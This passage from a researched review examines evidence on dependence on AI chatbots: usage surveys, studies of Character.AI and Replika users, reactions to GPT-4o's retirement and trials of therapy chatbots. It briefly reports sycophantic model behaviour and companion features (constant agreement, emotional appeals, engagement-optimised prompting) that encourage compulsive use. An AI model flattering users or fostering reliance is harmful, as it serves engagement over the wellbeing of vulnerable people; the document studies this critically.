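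Emotional topics are far more common than signs of attachment. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report on a document that an OpenAI employee gave to the newspaper. According to the document, about 15% of conversations sought life advice, nearly half of them about relationships and other interpersonal problems. Asking how to reply to a date's message is ordinary use, so counting such conversations as signs of dependence would greatly overstate the problem.

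OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods and users change. It also uses its own definition of attachment, so another company's figure would be comparable only if that company used the same definition and a similar detector. The same announcement says an update cut undesirable replies in conversations about emotional reliance by about 80%. That figure describes ChatGPT's behaviour and does not show that fewer people are attached to it.

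### How many people use chatbots for company

Surveys of the public can cover every chatbot at once. *ChatGPT is the most popular AI tool for people in the US* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which most users turned to AI for help with searches. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites recent American surveys in which 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Among teenagers, 16% used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. These shares are well below the 33% of British participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial who said they had used AI for company or support in the past year, perhaps because those participants were recruited from an online panel and were asked a broader question.

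Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, reports a much higher figure for teenagers. In its 2025 survey, cited in *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), about three-quarters of teenagers had used an AI companion at some point, and more than half did so at least a few times a month. Differences in the wording of the questions probably explain much of the gap. The three-quarters includes teenagers who tried a companion only once, and a teenager who acts out stories with a fictional character may not think of that as casual conversation.

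All these surveys measure use, not dependence. Studies that look more closely at attachment mostly exclude teenagers. OpenAI's analysis of voice users and the year-long study of Character.AI users both excluded anyone who reported being under 18. There is therefore the least evidence about teenagers, the age group that parents and legislators worry about most.

### A year with Character.AI

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI in the United States, about half of whom had already used it for more than a year. An average of 12 months later, 439 of them answered a second survey. The researchers measured how much the chatbot was part of each person's daily life (which they call intensity), how much the person used it for companionship, and how much the person confided in it. They measured wellbeing with a standard questionnaire.

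Intense use tended to persist. A participant whose intensity was one standard deviation above average at the start was, other things being equal, 0.43 standard deviations above average a year later. Intense users also later used the chatbot more for companionship and confided in it more. Of the 439 participants, 108 had stopped using it, and each extra standard deviation of intensity at the start nearly doubled the odds of continuing. Using the chatbot mainly for companionship made no significant difference to whether people stopped.

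Continued use would be expected if these users were dependent, but people also keep up hobbies they simply enjoy. The surveys included no questions about whether participants had tried to stop or how they felt when they couldn't use the chatbot. A quarter of those who returned had managed to give it up.

The main finding is that sustained use was associated with lower wellbeing, partly because heavier users spent less time with other people, but the links are weak. Intensity of use at the start had no significant direct association with wellbeing a year later. Its only association was indirect, through continued intense use, and was close to zero (−0.03 standard deviations).

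The estimate for time with other people multiplies two associations. A standard deviation more intensity at follow-up went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person, and a standard deviation more time with people went with about 0.14 standard deviations more wellbeing:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

Zhang and colleagues' figures do not support their claim that lower in-person contact "mainly explained" the link between chatbot use and wellbeing. After they accounted for in-person contact, an association of −0.06 remained, about three times as large as the part that contact explained. The remaining association was not statistically significant, but it may not be zero, because the study could not measure it precisely.

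The direction of cause is uncertain because the researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, alongside current chatbot use and wellbeing. Some people may have used the chatbot more because they had lost touch with friends, for instance after moving to a new city. As with heavy use in the MIT and OpenAI trial, adjusting for how people felt at the start cannot rule this out. Asking about in-person contact in both surveys would at least have helped check whether heavy users started with fewer friends, and surveys every month or two might have shown which change came first. Folk and Dunn's year-long survey, which repeated its questions, found small associations in both directions between chatbot use and isolation.

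The study also lost 63% of its participants, most of whom had left Prolific, the website used to recruit them, and could no longer be contacted. People who used the chatbot more intensely at the start were less likely to return, and so were people with higher wellbeing. If contented heavy users left Prolific for better-paid work while unhappy ones stayed, heavy use would be associated with low wellbeing among those who remained, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. The bias could also run the other way if the most dependent users dropped out. Zhang and colleagues adjusted their results using a statistical model of who returned, but such a model can't fully correct for differences that nobody recorded.

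### Signs of dependence in chats and Reddit posts

Nguyen and colleagues studied what attached users write, using conversations that adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated to an earlier project. They excluded transcripts that were pure storytelling, because a character's declaration of love reveals little about the person typing it. That left 114 transcripts from 110 people. Several readers checked each user message for 14 behaviours that the researchers associate with emotional overreliance and 35 kinds of harm that could result from the relationship with the chatbot.

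At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of transcripts, but the most common behaviours were mild. The two most frequent were confiding details of one's private life and treating the chatbot as a real companion, for example by asking it to share stories of its "life as a spy". Emotional dependence appeared in 16 transcripts, but the researchers used the label for seeking comfort or support from the chatbot itself, a looser standard than being unable to do without it. Two more worrying behaviours were very rare. The readers found five statements that the user no longer needed to talk to other people, and one case of compulsive return to the chatbot.

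When messages are counted instead of transcripts, only 9.8% of those users sent contained any of the behaviours, and five transcripts accounted for 60.7% of the messages that did. This matches OpenAI's finding that a few people account for much of the emotional use, though the sample here is far smaller.

Evidence of harm appeared in 12 transcripts, or 10.5%. Some of the harm was momentary, as with a man who told Replika that his wife was cheating on him and became distressed when it responded by asking his name. Other cases look more like dependence, such as a user who said she felt she had no one else to turn to. Nguyen and colleagues report that overreliance and harm often occurred together. However, one of their 14 behaviours is emotional dependence on the AI, and one of their harms is dependency, so some of this overlap follows from the definitions.

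The transcripts are also weak evidence of how dependence develops. Of the 303 people in the original project, 167 agreed to donate their data, and those with the most compromising chats may have refused. Among the transcripts the researchers kept, only those from 63 participants had usable dates, and half of these participants' histories covered less than about two and a half hours from first message to last.

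Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether language models could find the 14 behaviours automatically, as OpenAI's system does for attachment. At least one set-up worked satisfactorily for 12 of them. Every model missed every example of the other two, compulsive return (one example) and no longer needing other people (five examples). With so few examples, this is a very weak test, but it suggests that automated searches of chats may be least reliable for the behaviours that matter most for addiction.

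*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) draws on a much larger collection of 248,830 posts from seven Reddit forums about AI companions. The researchers used a language model to extract 8,207 descriptions of an exchange with a chatbot, then grouped these by the role the chatbot played. The most common roles were friend (36%), romantic partner (31%) and coach (13%). They then used the model to search for signs of six components of behavioural addiction, based on a framework by the psychologist Mark Griffiths: preoccupation, use to change one's mood, tolerance, withdrawal, conflict with the rest of life, and relapse.

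Mood change was the most common sign across all the roles. It appeared in 38% of interactions with romantic partners, while attachment appeared in 15%. Disruption to daily life was more often associated with coaches (25%) and with guardians (19%), the role that warns users away from harmful behaviour. If this is right, a safety rule that covers only romantic companions would miss much of the harm. But people often ask for a coach because their work or relationships are already in trouble, and a model analysing their posts could easily misattribute those problems to the chatbot.

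Agarwal and colleagues also set a low threshold for signs of addiction. One user wrote that after sending an AI companion a picture of a burrito they were "blushing and squirming and completely distracted at work". The researchers counted this as two signs, preoccupation and mood change. By that standard, most people who have just started dating would show signs of addiction to their partner. The researchers also replaced tolerance with attachment to the chatbot, so their results do not test the full framework.

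Human annotators agreed with the model's labels for signs of addiction in about 80% of a small sample, but they judged the same posts, and nobody interviewed the people who wrote them. The percentages describe interactions in posts, and someone in difficulty may post many times while a contented user posts nothing. For the largest forum, the researchers also kept only posts that other members had heavily upvoted, which may favour dramatic stories. The study can therefore suggest which roles deserve closer attention, but not how many users are addicted or which role is most addictive.

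### Do dependence scales measure dependence?

Researchers usually estimate how many people are dependent by counting those who score above a cut-off on a questionnaire. This works only if dependent people score highly. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do by asking 290 Americans aged 18 to 25, all of whom used AI chatbots at least weekly, whether they considered themselves dependent on them. Of these, 74 (26%) said they did, and the researchers compared their answers to existing scales with everyone else's.

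The self-described dependent group gave higher answers than the others, but their overall scores were still on the "disagree" side of every dependence scale. The median answers to some of the items that distinguished the groups were:

| Statement (paraphrased) | Range of answers | Dependent group | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| I become fully absorbed when using a chatbot | 1–4 | 3 | 1 |
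| I always need chatbots to be available | 1–5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| I rely on chatbots too much | 1–4 | 2 | 1 |
| I feel uneasy or upset when I can't use them | 1–4 | 2 | 1 |
| I am emotionally dependent on chatbots | 1–5 | 1 | 1 |
| I could not bear to lose access to them | 1–5 | 1 | 1 |

Milton and colleagues conclude that existing scales do not match young people's experience of dependence. In written answers, participants described using AI often and for almost everything, wanting to save time, and habitually handing over schoolwork, decisions and sometimes emotional problems. One said they had relied completely on AI to pass a maths class, and a programmer felt their coding skills were deteriorating. Only five of the 74 participants used chatbots for companionship.

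Much of this is practical reliance, not dependence in the sense used here, so a scale of emotional dependence should give these people low scores. The scales may therefore be working, and the participants may be using the word "dependent" loosely. But this does not explain the participants who described feeling slightly distressed when a chatbot was unavailable, or needing to talk to one before they could make a decision or calm down. The typical self-described dependent user also disagreed with the plain statement that they relied on chatbots too much. They may have thought they relied on AI heavily but not excessively, or they may have been reluctant to admit a fault.

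The result also affects how to interpret Fang and colleagues' trial of ChatGPT, which measured emotional dependence and problematic use with two of the scales that Milton and colleagues drew on. If people who feel dependent mostly choose the lowest answers on a scale, a trial that uses it has little chance of detecting a change in mild dependence. Critics such as Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues worry instead that scales label enthusiastic users as addicts. Both criticisms may be right, but about different items. The dependent group agreed most with the statement about absorption, which a contented user could also accept, and least with those about emotional dependence and unbearable loss. A low cut-off would classify as dependent many people who merely enjoy chatbots, while a high one would exclude nearly everyone who considers themselves dependent.

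Self-described dependent users typically used chatbots several times a day and the other group several times a week, but the two groups' session lengths did not differ significantly. A safeguard based on long sessions, such as a break reminder that appears after a set time, could miss someone who consults ChatGPT for two minutes before every decision.

Because of these problems, prevalence estimates depend heavily on how dependence is defined. In Milton and colleagues' sample, 26% described themselves as dependent. Counting only those who also used chatbots for companionship would leave five people, or less than 2%. Neither percentage applies to young Americans in general, because the researchers recruited through Prolific and a newsletter for interns, and accepted only people who used chatbots every week.

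Researchers can test a questionnaire for an established disorder by having clinicians interview some respondents and check whether those with high scores meet the diagnostic criteria. Chatbot dependence has no agreed criteria, so Milton and colleagues had to compare the scales with people's descriptions of themselves. Until researchers settle on a definition and test it in interviews, any reported percentage of "AI addicts" will depend as much on the questions and the cut-off score as on the users.

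## Users' accounts, and what happened when companions were changed or withdrawn

Questionnaires may miss people who cannot stop using a chatbot, but some of these people describe their experience on Reddit. Shen and colleagues searched 14 Reddit forums on AI, addiction or general advice for posts made between ChatGPT's release and April 2025. Software ranked the posts by how closely they matched the idea of chatbot addiction, and the lead researcher screened the top 100 from each forum by hand. With up to three top comments per post, this gave 794 entries. Three coders kept the 334 in which people described their own addictive use.

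### Three patterns of use

The coders sorted 224 of these entries into three types. In escapist role-play, users become immersed in stories they create with chatbots and come to prefer the stories to real life. Pseudosocial companion users treat a chatbot as a partner, friend or relative. Users in an epistemic rabbit hole compulsively ask a chatbot questions, often telling themselves that this is productive. The symptom figures below cover only the entries that mentioned a symptom (83 for escapist role-play, 58 for pseudosocial companion and 9 for epistemic rabbit hole).

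| | Escapist role-play | Pseudosocial companion | Epistemic rabbit hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 125 | 86 | 13 |
| What drew people in | Escape from stress; contact with favourite characters or celebrities | Intimacy; free therapy; a listener they could not hurt | Answers to endless questions |
| Features that encouraged use | Customisable stories; several chats at once | Constant agreement; appeals to the user's feelings | Instant replies |
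| Common background | Excessive daydreaming | Loneliness | None identified |
| Preoccupation | 66% | 47% | 4 of 9 |
| Conflict with other activities | 34% | 33% | 6 of 9 |
| Trouble managing emotions | 17% | 36% | 2 of 9 |
| Failed attempts to cut down | 23% | 22% | 0 of 9 |

Shen and colleagues trace all three types to what they call the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which a chatbot gives users exactly what they want for almost no effort. Sexual content appeared in 23 posts but was not limited to any one type.

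Some accounts clearly describe impaired control. One person kept deleting their chatbot app and downloading it again, and said that doing anything else made their chest hurt. Another reinstalled an app in a doctor's waiting room, spent 25 minutes in a sexual role-play, felt sick and deleted it. Two entries mentioned dreams about relapsing. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues had complained that such evidence was lacking. Still, only 45 of the 197 entries with symptoms mentioned a failed attempt to cut down, even though the researchers had searched for people who considered themselves addicted. Few users described tolerance in the usual sense of needing more and more time. More often they opened extra chats or began using the chatbot for more purposes, which a count of daily minutes could miss.

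In 79 entries, people said whether a method they tried had helped them stop. The most common approach, cutting down or deleting the app, helped in 13 cases and failed in 15. Role-players did better with substitutes such as writing stories, drawing, gaming or a hobby related to their characters, which helped in 18 of 19 cases. Spending more time with other people helped all four companion users who mentioned it and none of the three role-players. These numbers are too small to guide treatment, and people who managed to make friends may have been less dependent to begin with. Still, the results suggest that people need to replace whatever the chatbot was providing.

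### Few clinical cases

Clinicians have published very few case reports of compulsive chatbot use. Vasiliu's review of 48 publications describes only one patient, the man with five virtual lovers, whose case comes from *ChatGPT Addiction* (Lin, 2024). The review found no evidence-based treatment for the problem. Other published cases centre on psychosis. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who came to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot while receiving treatment for psychosis. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot in the three months before she arrived at hospital with delusions and hallucinations. Psychosis can make people withdraw from others, so heavy chatbot use in such cases may be a symptom of the illness, a contributor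 to it or both.

Published cases are so scarce that *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, which tries to gather them, lists a survey of 1,004 students and a conceptual article as "cases". Clinicians may be seeing more cases than they publish. More than 100 therapists and psychiatrists told The New York Times about their experiences with patients' chatbot use, and some were treating patients as if they had an addiction, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026). Such reports give clinicians a reason to look for the problem, but without detailed histories, nobody can check whether these patients had lost control of their use.

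### Replika in February 2023

Zhao and colleagues could study only people willing to give up ChatGPT for $40 a week. When a company changes or withdraws a companion, users lose it whether or not they are willing, including those most attached to it.

In early February 2023, Replika's parent company, Luka, removed erotic role-play worldwide without warning users, after an order from Italy's data protection authority. Companions that had returned users' advances now replied "let's change the subject". *AI Gossip* (2025) quotes a user who compared the change to being in love when "your partner got a damn lobotomy". Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

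De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023:

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts with terms for mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

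The daily share of negative posts rose by an average of 11 percentage points. It fell by one point over the same weeks of 2022, and by four points around an unrelated Replika update in June 2023, so the rise probably wasn't caused by the season or by users' usual complaints about updates. The posts cannot show how the typical user felt, because only 3,784 people wrote them and Replika had about 2.5 million active users.

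Distress was only part of the reaction. Posts mentioning refunds outnumbered those with mental health terms by five to one, and some customers had paid $299.99 for a lifetime subscription. The researchers read 100 posts that their software had classified as sad and found explicit sadness in 65. In 40, the writer was sad at having lost their Replika altogether.

De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine that their Replika, and various other things, no longer existed. On a 100-point scale, users expected to mourn their Replika (64) less than a pet (75) but more than a favourite brand (47), app, car, voice assistant or game character. But they expected to be about as disappointed at losing the app or the car as at losing Replika. The study covered only imagined losses and did not include the loss of a person. The researchers also recruited through Replika's official forums,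 with help from its chief executive, and about half of the respondents regarded their Replika as a partner.

Two further experiments tested what users mind about such changes. In one, 320 users of various companion apps imagined an update. Their average mourning score was 8 if the companion stayed the same, 51 if it turned cold and rejected them, and 39 if it turned cold but they could switch back to the old version. In the other, the score was 14 if the companion stayed the same and 21 if it became better at understanding language. If it could also now talk to thousands more users and love hundreds of them, the score was 40. A technical improvement can therefore feel like a loss if it damages the relationship. On 24 March, Luka let people who had joined before February 2023 return to the old version. The analysis of posts stops in February, so it does not show how quickly they recovered.

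Users have also grieved over changes that didn't involve erotic content. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) found a similar response to a December 2020 Replika update that wiped companions' shared history with their users. When another app, Soulmate, shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to research cited by Nguyen and colleagues.

### GPT-4o, from replacement to retirement

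OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model that had received the sycophantic update in April, when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. One user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared the old model to a friend and wrote, "I cried all morning." Others complained that GPT-5 was slower or reasoned badly. According to Al Jazeera's *Women with AI ‘boyfriends’ mourn lost love after ‘cold’ ChatGPT upgrade*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the day after the launch that paying subscribers could go back to GPT-4o. He said the company would watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep it. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

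Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 of their posts and found attachment to the model in 27%, practical reliance on it in 13% and both in 6%. About two-thirds of the posts therefore expressed neither. Many users objected to losing a choice they had paid for. According to The Decoder's summary of the study, *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*, people who felt forced into the change were more likely to demand rights and fair treatment, but no more likely to express attachment.

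*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) draws on a larger collection of posts. Its counts and percentages imply that the researchers could classify roughly 57,400 of them. About 15% of these concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o, 11% the campaign itself, and 10% users' rights and the governance of AI. Even if a different person had written every post, the protesters would have been fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users. OpenAI flagged a far larger share of users for possible emotional attachment, although most attached users probably never post about it.

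The protesters called GPT-4o's successors cold and robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this complaint and concluded that the newer models were no less empathetic. If so, some users missed a particular personality more than warmth in general. The smaller #Keep4o study quotes one user as saying, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

Other users think that a companion can survive a change of model. *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, a forum summary of research from the MIT Media Lab, reports that distress depended less on the technical change than on how users interpreted it. Many distinguished the companion from the company and the model that ran it. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) studied how such users try to maintain and recover their companions.

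### Dependence or grief?

Vasiliu compares the reaction to Replika's change to withdrawal and suggests that erotic role-play had made the companion emotionally necessary to some users. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* also raises the possibility of addiction-like withdrawal, but notes that distress may be an expected response to suddenly losing a source of support.

The evidence from Replika and GPT-4o fits grief somewhat better. Users minded most when a change damaged the relationship, and some would not accept a substitute. However, people can grieve for someone they also depended on, and forum posts rarely give enough history to tell. Four observations would help to separate the two:

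| What to observe | More likely with dependence | More likely with grief alone |
|---|---|---|
| An evening's outage, when the companion is sure to return | Serious distress | Mild annoyance |
| An equally warm replacement | Much of the distress goes | Little comfort |
| Life before the loss | Distress whenever the companion was unavailable; in addiction, neglected sleep or work and failed attempts to stop | Enjoyable use that fitted around other activities |
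| Life some months later | Possibly better than before, once the urge to return has faded | No better than before, and perhaps lonelier |

Whether users replace a lost companion is the least conclusive test of dependence, because someone may depend on one particular companion. How they lived before the loss is the most informative, but people who are angry or bereaved may remember it inaccurately, so researchers need to ask them before the companion is changed or withdrawn.

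None of these forum studies could compare similar users who did and did not lose a companion. A company retiring a model could make that comparison possible by withdrawing it a month early from a randomly chosen half of its users. Researchers could survey both groups, including people who never post, before the announcement and again during that month. The difference between the groups would show how much distress the loss caused, and the earlier answers would show whether the distress fell mainly on people who already couldn't cope with an outage or cut down their use.

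## Therapy chatbots and other digital health products

Patients who quit a treatment early usually get little from it, so the makers of health apps try hard to keep people coming back. Woebot was a chatbot that taught cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which patients learn to notice and question negative thoughts. Online CBT worked, but many people did not stick with it. Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) hoped that conversation would solve this problem, and tested Woebot on 70 students for two weeks in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*.

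To keep patients using them, therapy apps commonly rely on daily prompts, a warm tone, memory of what the patient has said, and availability at any hour. Companion apps use the same features, which critics suspect of making their users dependent. A law that banned these features outright might prevent that harm in therapy apps but also make the apps ineffective.

### Choosing when to prompt a patient

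An adaptive health app has to decide whether to contact the patient now and what to offer if the patient responds. Woebot, whose daily conversations lasted five to ten minutes, chose the next exercise based on the patient's answer to a question about mood. Psychologists had approved every message in advance. Wysa, a similar app, uses AI to interpret what people write, but its staff also prepare its replies in advance. Newer products generate their replies, so they can adapt the wording as well as the exercise.

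For the first decision, an app can follow a fixed rule, such as one notification a day, or learn from each patient's past responses. What it learns depends on what its designers reward. Suppose a patient opens 60% of prompts sent at 11 p.m., when she is lying awake, and 20% of those sent at 5 p.m. The late conversation relieves her by 1 point on some scale of distress. The early one helps her by 4 points, because she can still plan her evening. The average benefit per prompt is:

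11 p.m.: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

5 p.m.: 0.2 × 4 = 0.8

Suppose a user of a therapy app opens the most prompts at 11 p.m., when she can't sleep, but gets the most relief from those sent at 5 p.m. An app rewarded for opened prompts will send them at 11 p.m., while one rewarded for relief will send them at 5 p.m. The late prompts may also teach her to reach for her phone whenever she can't sleep. Designers of fitness trackers face a similar choice, because rewarding an unbroken run of active days could get an idle person moving but could also push an anxious one to exercise through an injury.

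### The Therabot trial

Researchers at Dartmouth College tested Therabot in the first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot that generates its own replies. They used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

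Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users of the Therabot chatbot who had depression. Part of that fall would have happened anyway, because people on the waiting list also improved. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that depression scores, on a scale that runs to 27, fell by 6.1 points after four weeks with Therabot and by 2.6 without it. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points. Therabot therefore made a difference of about 3.5 points, which is still a good result, though some of it may be because participants knew whether they were getting treatment.

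The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* gives average use of the chatbot, Therabot, as 260 messages and 6.2 hours, spread over 24 days. That is about 15 minutes on each day of use, far less than the two hours every evening of the user imagined at the start. These figures must cover more than the first four weeks, the period given in the summary, because at least one person used Therabot on 60 days. Use ranged from a single message to 1,557.

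Patients rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a human therapist. They often started conversations themselves, sometimes in the middle of the night. Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, had not expected people to "almost treat the software like a friend".

The trial listed symptoms, patients' bond with the chatbot, use and satisfaction as outcomes, but not dependence. Nobody took Therabot away during the eight weeks, so the results cannot show how patients would have managed without it. Someone who kept starting conversations after the prompts stopped might have been dependent, or might still have been depressed and found the chatbot useful.

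### Bonds within five days

Therapists measure this bond with a questionnaire called the Working Alliance Inventory, which asks patients to rate statements from 1 to 5. High scores tend to predict successful therapy. The makers of Woebot and Wysa gave it to new users within five days of their first conversation, replacing the word "therapist" with the chatbot's name. *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent* (Darcy, 2021) covered 36,070 Woebot users. *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)* (Beatty, Malik and colleagues, 2022) covered 1,205 Wysa users with symptoms of anxiety or depression.

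| Statement (paraphrased) | Woebot | Wysa |
|---|---|---|
| We respect each other | 4.20 | 4.40 |
| It likes me | 3.89 | 3.72 |
| It cares about me even when it disapproves of what I do | 3.54 | 3.86 |
| It gives me new ways to see my problem | 2.93 | 3.23 |
| I am clearer about how I might change | 2.53 | 2.92 |

Users rated their bond with the chatbot at an average of 3.8 for Woebot and 4.0 for Wysa, about the same as patients rate their bond with human therapists after several weeks. Users were less sure that the chatbot had helped them. That is natural after five days, but it means the bond formed before most of the benefit.

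Both papers have authors who worked for the companies. Only a fifth of eligible Woebot users answered the questions, and fewer than 2% of invited Wysa users were in the sample, so people who disliked the apps are probably missing. The chatbots also asked the questions themselves, so users may have felt it was rude to give negative answers, such as saying that Woebot didn't like them.

Even so, the scores are too high to dismiss, and neither app pretended to be a person. Woebot presented itself as a robot with robot friends and habits, and Darcy suspects this transparency strengthened the bond. If so, reminding people that they are talking to a machine may do little to prevent attachment.

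Beatty and colleagues also searched conversations for signs of bonding. They counted one user's message to Wysa, "You're the only person that helps me and listens to my problems", as evidence of a good alliance. Nguyen and colleagues read companion-app transcripts and treated a user's feeling that she had no one else to turn to as evidence of harm. Both readings are reasonable, and researchers cannot use the alliance questionnaire to decide between them because it has no question about life without the chatbot.

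### Lonelier students used it more

A larger trial in Israel suggests who is likely to rely on such products. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) assigned 977 distressed university students to a chatbot called Kai, weekly group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks (*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*). Anat Shoshani is chief psychologist at the company behind Kai.

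Kai's users ended with lower anxiety than either of the other groups, by about two points on a 21-point scale. Roughly half of that gap arose because the other students became more anxious during what Shoshani called a period of national stress. Kai's users were still less anxious than the others three months after the programme ended, although a third of participants had dropped out by then. This is some evidence against a relapse when treatment stops, provided the students had stopped using Kai.

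Students who were very lonely used Kai about twice as much as those who were not. Anxiety fell more among lonely and insecurely attached students, and their greater use statistically accounted for the difference. This pattern could mean that the treatment was reaching the people who needed it most or that lonely students were beginning to depend on it, and the trial had no measure that could distinguish the two. People who feel a treatment working may also use it more, so the link between use and improvement need not mean that more use is better.

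The same team published another report on what appears to be the same trial. According to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026), students spent an average of 83 minutes a week with Kai, spread over three days, and 61% were still active in the twelfth week. *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) adds that Kai's users became less likely to say they would seek traditional therapy. They may no longer have needed it, but if a chatbot replaces a therapist for someone who does need one, it has displaced human help in a way that loneliness scales would not measure.

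Not every trial finds a benefit to weigh against these risks. In *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention*, Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2026) gave the chatbot Wysa to patients waiting for talking therapy in London. Depression scores fell by 2.6 points both with and without the app. The trial was planned for 480 patients but finished with 46, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The paper's introduction lists emotional dependence among the possible harms of such chatbots, but the trial did not include it as an outcome.

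### When the treatment stops

Researchers seldom check on patients after a chatbot programme ends. *The Development and Use of AI Chatbots for Health Behavior Change*, a review, found such follow-ups in 5 of 33 studies. In one, large effects on quitting smoking were still present at 52 weeks. In another, an effect on eating disorder symptoms halved between weeks 12 and 24. These follow-ups show whether a benefit lasts, but not whether people miss the chatbot.

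Woebot's closure could have provided better evidence, but no published study appears to have followed its users afterwards. In April 2025 the company emailed users to say it would retire the app on 30 June. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reports that they could download their conversations until then.

A few months earlier, Tingley (2025), reporting for The New York Times, had met some young patients who used Woebot at a clinic in Ohio. One, a 14-year-old boy, checked in with the app every evening and had begun leaving family arguments to talk to it in his room. "It helps me calm myself down," he said. He may have been learning to manage his anger himself or coming to need the app to do it. His therapist could not see what he wrote to Woebot.

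Getting worse after a shutdown doesn't by itself show that such a patient was dependent on the app. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* warns that symptoms may return because of an ordinary relapse, the loss of support or a treatment whose effects wear off. Fear of being without the app would be a clearer sign of dependence in a patient whose symptoms stay mild.

Zhao and colleagues showed that a withdrawal trial is practical with ordinary ChatGPT users, who were still less lonely two weeks after the ban ended. Researchers would have to be more careful with patients. They could wait until the patients had recovered, then randomly choose half of them to go without the app for a week, with a clinician on call.

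### Reliance with and without an end

Many therapists would say this worry misunderstands treatment. Patients often rely on their therapist midway through therapy, and a good therapist plans for that reliance to end. In the process AI-DICE describes, the therapist and patient agree at the outset on what would count as finished, meet less often as the patient improves, and use the last sessions to review what the patient can now do alone. Under the American Psychological Association's ethics code, psychologists are to stop therapy when the patient no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit or is being harmed by it. Patients tend to find the ending natural if they agree to it, but report disappointment and worry if it is imposed on them.

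A chatbot that is always available has no such ending unless someone designs one. It also removes a safeguard, the time between weekly sessions when patients practice coping on their own. A patient who can ask for reassurance at two in the morning may never find out that they would have coped without it. For some anxious people, frequent reassurance keeps the anxiety going.

Shoshani responds, according to Dolan, that people can have panic attacks or feel lonely between appointments. Jacobson points out that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider, so for many people the alternative to a chatbot is no help. Treatment also does not always have to end, as with diabetes, where nobody expects a patient to plan for life without insulin.

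AI-DICE proposes a compromise called "scaffold then fade", in which the chatbot gives a lot of guidance at first, then prompts less often and leaves more to the patient. Patients would know this from the start and could help set the pace. The paper also concludes that some form of continued access may be safer than even a well-planned ending. Both are possible if the patient keeps the app but needs it less. Nobody has yet shown that fading works with chatbots, and a company that sells monthly subscriptions has little reason to try it, though a hospital that pays for the app and wants its patients to get well has more.

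### Medical devices, wellness apps and AI therapy

In the United States, a product's stated purpose largely determines whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews it. Its digital health advisory committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, which the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines as products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. The committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, said general-purpose AI tools were not the subject of the meeting, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Members did raise the possible effects of long-term engagement with AI, as ICT&health's *FDA assesses AI-driven digital mental health devices* (2025) reports. By December 2025 the FDA had not approved any generative AI tool for mental health, according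 to Venable's *The Mind, the Machine, and the Model Drift* (2025).

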